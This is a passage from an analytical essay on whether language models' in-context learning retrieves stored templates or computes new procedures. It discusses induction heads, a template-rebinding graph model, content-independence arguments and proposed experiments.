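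Other results make it hard to tell how much the models learned from the examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, accuracy started low but came close to normal with enough examples, which suggests that the models relied mostly on the examples. Yet GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had a negative label, and such examples can't show how to tell a "yes" from a "no".

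Accuracy also depended on whether the models followed the required format. On a yes-or-no question in one maze task, accuracy averaged 9% with the worst prompt, mostly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Millière and Buckner warn that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, or pass because the test was in its training data. They cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming contest problems that were not in its training data.

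De Wynter concluded that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning, and attributed the fragility to next-token prediction in general. The study tested only four models, none of them reasoning models, which is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. De Wynter expected reasoning models to do better but to have similar weaknesses. On the renamed Blocksworld problems, o1-preview did far better than GPT-4, which suggests that the improvement can be large.

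### Invented symbols and unfamiliar games

*Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani et al., 2023) also gave early evidence of breadth. Language models could continue sequences produced by randomly generated grammars and solve some of the original ARC puzzles, and they kept part of this ability when random tokens replaced the usual symbols. This result, the copying of random sequences, and the ABA and ABB experiments all support the idea that in-context computation generalizes across content, though in each case performance depended somewhat on which tokens the researchers used.

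The best evidence that in-context computation generalizes within a family of tasks comes from small models, because researchers know exactly what was in their training data. But the transformers that could handle new linear functions or new artificial languages had trained on many others from the same family, and a model that can fit any linear function may still be unable to solve a maze.

Large language models cover many more families, but what is new to them is harder to establish. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games shows that a current system can work out many different sets of unexplained rules. The limits de Wynter found in older models are therefore a poor guide to what such systems can do.

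Even this score doesn't establish generality over algorithms. The games are a finite sample, and new rules can combine familiar ones. The system also produced a lot of intermediate text and kept information between moves, and the proofs show that a transformer needs these resources for long computations. Its success is evidence of what a model can do over many steps with a memory, but how much the same model could learn from a prompt in a single pass remains open.

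## Whether content-independent mechanisms refute the retrieval account

Critics of the retrieval account often point to induction heads and similar mechanisms, which can work on sequences that the training data never contained. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Some of the mechanisms that language models use to learn from a prompt work for any content.
2. Retrieving a template depends on stored content.
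3. These mechanisms produce the abilities in dispute.
4. Retrieving templates therefore does not explain those abilities.

Millière and Buckner come close to this argument. They stress that induction heads do not rely on memorised statistics about which token follows which. They also describe a small transformer that learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then developed a general method that represents numbers as rotations and combines them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Millière and Buckner take this as evidence against the view that language models are giant lookup tables.

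That is good evidence against lookup tables, but someone who thinks the network retrieves stored programs can accept all of it, because the rotation method is itself a program that the network stored. Whether the argument works against templates and programs depends on what counts as content.

### How far the mechanisms work for any content

Models can copy random sequences almost perfectly, and the heads that assign abstract roles produce similar outputs for very different tokens. But models copy rare tokens less reliably, and tokens that never appeared in training are even harder to copy. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) studied these unseen tokens in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* They define a template as a string with wildcards, such as "αα" or "αβ", where different Greek letters stand for different tokens. "AA" matches "αα" and "AB" matches "αβ".

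They prove that a sufficiently wide one-layer transformer, trained on enough varied examples to tell such templates apart, will also give the right answers for "CC" and "CD" when C and D are new. But they also prove that transformers with large token vectors fail to copy a new token, even if the whole task is to repeat the input. Adding one trainable number to each head solves this problem by letting the head pass on a token's vector unchanged.

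"Any content" must therefore mean any token the model has learned to represent. This restriction is modest, because unfamiliar combinations of familiar tokens are enough to make the case against stored combinations.

A mechanism can also work for any token and still handle only a few arrangements. Niu and colleagues gave models lists of four random tokens, each followed by the item from one fixed position, and then a new list. The models had to copy the item from the same position:

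| Item to copy | Pythia, 12 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Guessing among the four items would give 25%. The tokens were equally random in every row, so unfamiliar content can't explain the failures in the middle. This result could arise if the models had templates for "copy the first" and "copy the last" but not for the two middle items. Imprecise information about position could also produce it, as it seems to in long lists of people and their attributes.

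### What a template has to store

Philosophers describe content-independence more exactly. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, calls a step content-specific if it gives good results only because of the particular inputs and outputs involved, as when a step turns certain images into the label "train". A non-content-specific step applies the same procedure to everything. For example, the inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is just as good with other words in place of "sparrow" and "Abe".

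Shea argues that content-specific steps scale poorly to long inputs, because a system that dedicates machinery to each possible sequence needs exponentially more of it as sequences get longer. In 2021, before the main research on induction heads, Shea used GPT-3's few-shot learning as an example of this content-specific approach. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) instead cites induction heads as an example of non-content-specific computation. It adds that neural networks don't strictly separate the two kinds of computation, and that both people and language models reason more accurately about familiar, plausible content.

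Shea also points out that a network can learn a non-content-specific procedure. This creates a problem for the argument against retrieval, because a procedure that works for any content can still come from training.

The argument against the retrieval account assumes that retrieval depends on stored content and that some mechanisms work for all content. Both premises are true of stored strings, so the argument works against that version of the account, at least for abilities such as copying. For templates with open slots, no single meaning of "content" makes both premises true. If "content" means tokens, the first premise is false, because such a template stores an arrangement without the tokens that fill it. If "content" also includes arrangements and operations, the first premise is true, but it is unclear whether any mechanism works for all content, since an induction head applies one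 stored operation and is little use when a prompt requires a different one.

### A model that retrieves templates and fills their slots

A defender of retrieval can do more than point out this ambiguity. Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023), in *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, built a model that retrieves stored templates and applies them to tokens it has never encountered. The model is not a transformer. It is a clone-structured causal graph, which treats a text as a path through a set of hidden states. Each state produces one token, and the probability of a text is

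P(x₁ … x_N) = Σ P(z₁) · P(z₂ | z₁) · … · P(z_N | z_N₋₁),

where the sum runs over all paths z₁ to z_N whose states produce the tokens x₁ to x_N.

Several states can produce the same token, and Swaminathan and colleagues call these clones. "Bank" can have one clone for "bank robber" and another for "river bank", so the model can predict different words after each. Different phrases can also share a clone. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same state for "and", the model gives some probability to "bread and honey", a phrase that was not in its data.

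Suppose the model has learned to reverse five letters, using a path that produces "[ A B C D E ] [ E D C B A ]". The clones of A form a slot, so if one of them changes its token, the other must change too. The path and its slots, without the letters, are the template. Given the new list "[ K M N P R ]", the model fills the slots in a process called rebinding:

1. It gives every state a tiny probability of producing any token, because otherwise the new tokens would make the prompt impossible.
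2. At each position, it calculates how probable every token is, given all the other tokens in the prompt.
3. Where it gave the actual token a probability above a threshold, it keeps the state as an anchor. The brackets are anchors here.
4. Where it gave a different token a probability above the threshold, it marks the state for change. It predicted A where the prompt has K, for example.
5. It re-estimates which tokens the marked states produce and leaves the path alone. The slots for A, B, C, D and E now hold K, M, N, P and R.
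6. It follows the most probable path onwards and outputs "[ R P N M K ]".

The model does the re-estimation with expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between working out which states the prompt probably passed through and updating what those states produce.

The same process can choose between templates. Suppose a prompt contains "[ K M N ] [ N M K ]" as an example and then a new list. The brackets fit a template for reversing the list, and also two that shift every item one place forward or backward, with the item at the end wrapping around. Each template would put these tokens in its slots, first from the input list and then from the output list:

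| Template | First slot | Second slot | Third slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | K, K | M, M | N, N |
| Shift forward | K, M | M, K | N, N |
| Shift backward | K, K | M, N | N, M |

Only the reversal template puts the same token in each slot both times. The other two templates have conflicting evidence for two of their slots, so they become less probable. In the cases Swaminathan and colleagues traced, one round of re-estimation was enough to find the right template.

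### What the template model could do

On the artificial text that Xie and colleagues had used to study recall, the model had to infer which of five hidden concepts a prompt came from. With 50 clones per token and examples 8 or 10 tokens long, it predicted the last token of an example correctly at least 95% of the time, even with no earlier examples in the prompt. With 10 clones per token, accuracy fell below 75%. Like Xie and colleagues' transformers, the model failed on new concepts.

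Swaminathan and colleagues then trained the model on 13 algorithms, nine for lists and four for matrices. The training prompts described each algorithm in five different ways, and the lists held three to six items. In the tests, every list and matrix contained tokens absent from training. The prompt gave either an instruction or a single worked example, and the largest model scored as follows:

| Task | Instruction | One example |
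|---|---|---|
| All 13 algorithms | 89% | 91% |
| Return the first item | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a list | 100% | 88% |
| Repeat each item | 75% | 62% |
| Shift a list forward | 56% | 88% |
| Transpose a matrix | 100% | 100% |
| Shift a matrix's columns | 17% | 50% |

Each test had only 100 prompts, or about eight per algorithm, so the scores for individual algorithms are rough. Scores clearly depended on model size. A model with about a third of the capacity scored 54% with instructions and 49% with examples, and one with a thirtieth scored zero on both.

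The errors show that retrieval and binding can fail separately. When prompted to flip "[ S E J ]", the model returned "[ S S E E J J ]", so it put the right tokens into the wrong template. In another case, it used the template for repeating each item, but the template was faulty and left out two of the repeats.

Without rebinding, the model did not find the right algorithm even when given a complete worked example with new tokens. Swaminathan and colleagues concluded that inferring a stored concept, as Xie and colleagues proposed, can explain the five-concept results but not the algorithms. Critics of the retrieval account are therefore right that something besides retrieval has to handle new content, but this extra step can work together with retrieval, as it does in the same model.

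Rebinding also let a version of the model trained on English use new words. After a passage that used "terras" in place of "planets", the model used "terras" to fill a blank in a sentence about things that orbit the sun. The paper gives five such examples, which show that the model can do this but are too few to show how often it would succeed.

### Whether transformers do the same

Swaminathan and colleagues hypothesize that transformers work like the template model, but they did not test this on a transformer. The template model changes some of its parameters, the table of which state produces which token, while it processes a prompt, whereas a transformer's weights stay fixed. They suggest that a transformer could do the equivalent in its internal vectors. In their conjecture, its layers hold many templates that combine tokens and positions, and compare them with the prompt at different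 starting points. The templates that fit best would then control what the transformer copies.

Some findings about transformers fit the conjecture. Abstract roles resemble slots, and the tags that link people to their attributes could also link each slot to its contents. But the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found seem to predict the next role from the examples in the prompt, so at least part of the arrangement may come from the prompt instead of a stored template.

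A content-independent mechanism would be useful when a template appears only in the prompt. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues study such prompts in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024). If the prompt pairs "GBq3 x" with "x x" and then gives "GBq3 a", the answer should be "a a". Because "GBq3" is made up, a model can't rely on the meaning of a word like "twice". In a harder example, the pattern is also random and rearranges several groups of meaningless symbols.

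A model is very unlikely to have stored a long random pattern in advance. To complete it, the model has to work out the template from the example, perhaps by combining smaller operations it has stored. Smolensky and colleagues designed by hand a slightly modified transformer that completes such patterns, but they leave open whether trained models use the same method.

### Retrieval from the prompt and from the weights

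In the retrieval account, models retrieve patterns from their weights, but "retrieval" can also describe looking things up in the prompt. An induction head retrieves from the prompt when it finds an earlier token and copies the one after it. One step of gradient descent also does this when read as a similarity-weighted sum of the prompt's labels. Evidence that models look things up in the prompt therefore does not support the retrieval account.

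The literature uses "retrieval" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls in-context learning "retrieval-based" when a model handles new sequences from tasks it trained on, meaning that the model retrieves the task from its weights. Yang and colleagues' "retrieval heads" instead fetch tokens from the prompt.

To find out where an answer came from, one can change the prompt and leave the weights alone. If "K7 Q2" in a prompt becomes "K7 M5", an induction head favours M5 after the next K7. The link between the two tokens must therefore come from the prompt, although the weights still supply the operation that uses it. Most tasks draw on both:

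| Task | What the prompt supplies | What the weights supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random pair | Which token followed which | How to match and copy |
| Label reviews "foo" or "bar" | Which label goes with which kind of review | How to tell good reviews from bad ones |
| Name a country's capital after some examples | Which fact about the country to give | The name of the capital |
| Apply the laws of an invented country | The laws | How to interpret and apply laws |

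The last task is like those in *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes fictional legal systems. *CL-bench* also distinguishes the new knowledge that such tasks supply in the prompt from the reasoning ability the model already has.

Niu and colleagues designed a task that requires both the prompt and the model's weights. The prompt describes a hypothetical in which Canada and Germany have switched capitals, so Canada's capital is now Berlin, and the model must name Germany's. The answer, Ottawa, is not in the prompt, so the model has to get the name from its weights. But the weights link Ottawa to Canada, so the model needs the prompt to link it to Germany instead. Neither "retrieval" nor "learning from context" alone fully describes this process.

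### When a template amounts to a program

The argument from content-independence does not rule out templates with open slots, but such templates may not differ much from programs. For example, one template that Boix-Adserà and colleagues give, "print(α)" with α as the answer, is also a complete one-line program.

Templates and programs differ when the size of the problem changes, as when a list to be reversed grows from five items to nine. Suppose the task is to name the more common of two symbols in a string of three. Boix-Adserà and colleagues encode this with four templates, "ααα", "ααβ", "αβα" and "βαα", all with the answer α. Strings of length k require 2^(k−1) templates, which is 16 for length five and more than a million for length 21. A program that counts the symbols stays the same length for every string.

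The list templates in the clone-structured graph have a similar limit. They handle different lengths by branching at the closing bracket, but reversal needs a separate slot for every item, so a model trained on lists of up to six items should have no slot for a seventh.

Using templates repeatedly removes much of this limit. Smolensky and colleagues wrote the program for their hand-built transformer in a language of simple rules. Each rule checks whether certain variables have certain values and, if so, writes values into other variables. A single rule does less than most templates, yet Smolensky and colleagues prove that the language can express any computation. If a model can feed the result of one template into another as often as it needs to, it makes little difference whether we say that it fills templates or runs programs. What it can compute depends on how many steps it can take and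 how freely it can combine them.

### Abilities that depend on stored knowledge

The argument also assumes that content-independent mechanisms produce the abilities in dispute. Researchers have traced such mechanisms for copying, assigning labels and following abstract patterns, but Kambhampati's claims are mostly about planning, and Chollet's are about puzzles that require new solutions. A circuit that copies random tokens is not evidence that the same model plans in a content-independent way, because a network can use a general method for one task and stored associations for another.

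*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites studies that suggest such a mixture. In one, language models seemed to do arithmetic with a collection of memorised rules of thumb instead of a general algorithm. In another, models did worse on school mathematics problems after superficial changes to the problems. These results may not apply to current models, but they are compatible with what is known about induction heads.

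A transformer can fail on test prompts from a different distribution without having memorised any functions, although the same paper treats such failures in regression transformers as a sign of memorisation. For example, a transformer that takes gradient steps at a learning rate fixed by training will fail on inputs of an unusual size. The failures do show that training shaped the method, whether that method is a general algorithm with badly chosen settings or a store of tasks.

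In abstractive tasks, the answer isn't in the prompt. For example, after "cat -> Katze" and "owl -> Eule", a model should complete "dog" with "Hund". The heads that identify the task may work in much the same way for many words and relations. This general mechanism selects the kind of answer, but the answer itself comes from the weights. Hapax models learned many such tasks with much less copying, so the induction circuit may not be necessary even for selecting the kind of answer.

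Any good explanation of these tasks therefore includes retrieval from the weights. This only weakly supports the retrieval account, since nobody doubts that language models store facts. The account's distinctive claim is that the model also learned the procedure during training and the prompt only selects it. That is plausible for translation, but less so for a long random pattern that appears only in the prompt.

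### Which versions of the claim survive

Language models do more than fetch or blend stored strings, because they can copy random sequences almost perfectly and apply rules to arbitrary tokens. Small transformers trained on enough regression tasks also do more than choose or average tasks from training, because they predict new functions better than any average of the stored ones would. It is harder to establish whether this second result holds for language models, because nobody has a list of the tasks they trained on.

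Templates with slots remain a serious possibility. They are compatible with the copying results and with abstract roles, and the clone-structured graph shows that the idea works in practice. The main evidence that transformers use them is that performance depends on how a prompt is arranged even when its tokens are random, but other explanations could also account for this.

Content-independent mechanisms also don't refute the claim that models store programs but can't create new ones, since stored and new programs can both be content-independent. In the statement quoted in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, Chollet contrasts solving ax + b = c by applying a memorised method with working out a method from knowledge of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Both approaches work for any values of a, b and c (as long as a isn't zero), so a test with new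 numbers can't show which one a model used. Chollet made an exception for models that search or adapt during a task, so the recent successes on unfamiliar games don't establish what a model can do in a single pass.

Some versions of the retrieval account are so broad that no discovery about mechanisms could count against them. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues consider explanations of in-context learning based on Bayesian inference, gradient descent and fine-tuning, and argue that all of them imply reliance on "priors from pre-training data". This is true, but it is also true of any trained network, since an untrained one can't do these tasks at all.

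They also say that a model's success shows it can apply knowledge to a truly new problem only if extrapolation guided by the prompt cannot explain that success. When a prompt contains examples, a defender of the retrieval account can nearly always offer that explanation. Describing trained reasoning as compiled retrieval has the same weakness.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that models will do worse on variants of a task that are rare in the training data, and that learning from examples cannot take a model much beyond what the examples demonstrate. These claims are more useful than the general thesis about priors because evidence could count against either of them.

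### Experiments that could separate the surviving versions

Li and Webb's reversed-role test is a good model for such experiments because a network that compares tokens answers it differently from one that relies on learned associations. A test of templates should draw a similar distinction by using an arrangement that the model has not stored.

One option is to draw the arrangement at random. A prompt could show 20 distinct tokens, the same tokens in a random order, and then a new list to rearrange in the same way. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far more than any model has weights, so a model couldn't store a separate template for each. If it succeeded on randomly chosen orders without writing out intermediate steps, it would have to build the arrangement from smaller parts. Operations such as "put the seventh item third" would be enough, and there are only 400 of them.

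Success would be more informative than failure, since a model might fail only because it represents positions imprecisely. The poor results for the second and third items in lists of four suggest that older models would often fail for this reason. Researchers would first need to check that the model can copy an item from any single position.

Another experiment would withhold a combination of familiar operations. Researchers could train a small transformer to reverse lists and to repeat each item, but never both on the same list. The test prompt would pair "[ K M N ]" with "[ N N M M K K ]" and then give a new list. A model that only retrieves whole templates should fail, since none of its templates does both, while a model that can combine stored programs should succeed. Swaminathan and colleagues leave such composition to future work, so a transformer that managed it after training on their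 data would do something their current model isn't designed to do.

The same training data would also allow a test of the internal mechanism. The clone-structured graph formed 13 loosely connected clusters, one for each algorithm. If a transformer also stores its templates separately, removing the right components should damage one algorithm and leave most of the others intact, whereas if it interprets every example with shared components, the damage should spread across many algorithms. Yang and colleagues found some of both in a language model, where every task went through the same sequence of stages but synonyms and antonyms used largely different heads. In a model trained from scratch, researchers could also vary the number of algorithms and see whether heads become more widely shared as separate templates take up more of the network's capacity.
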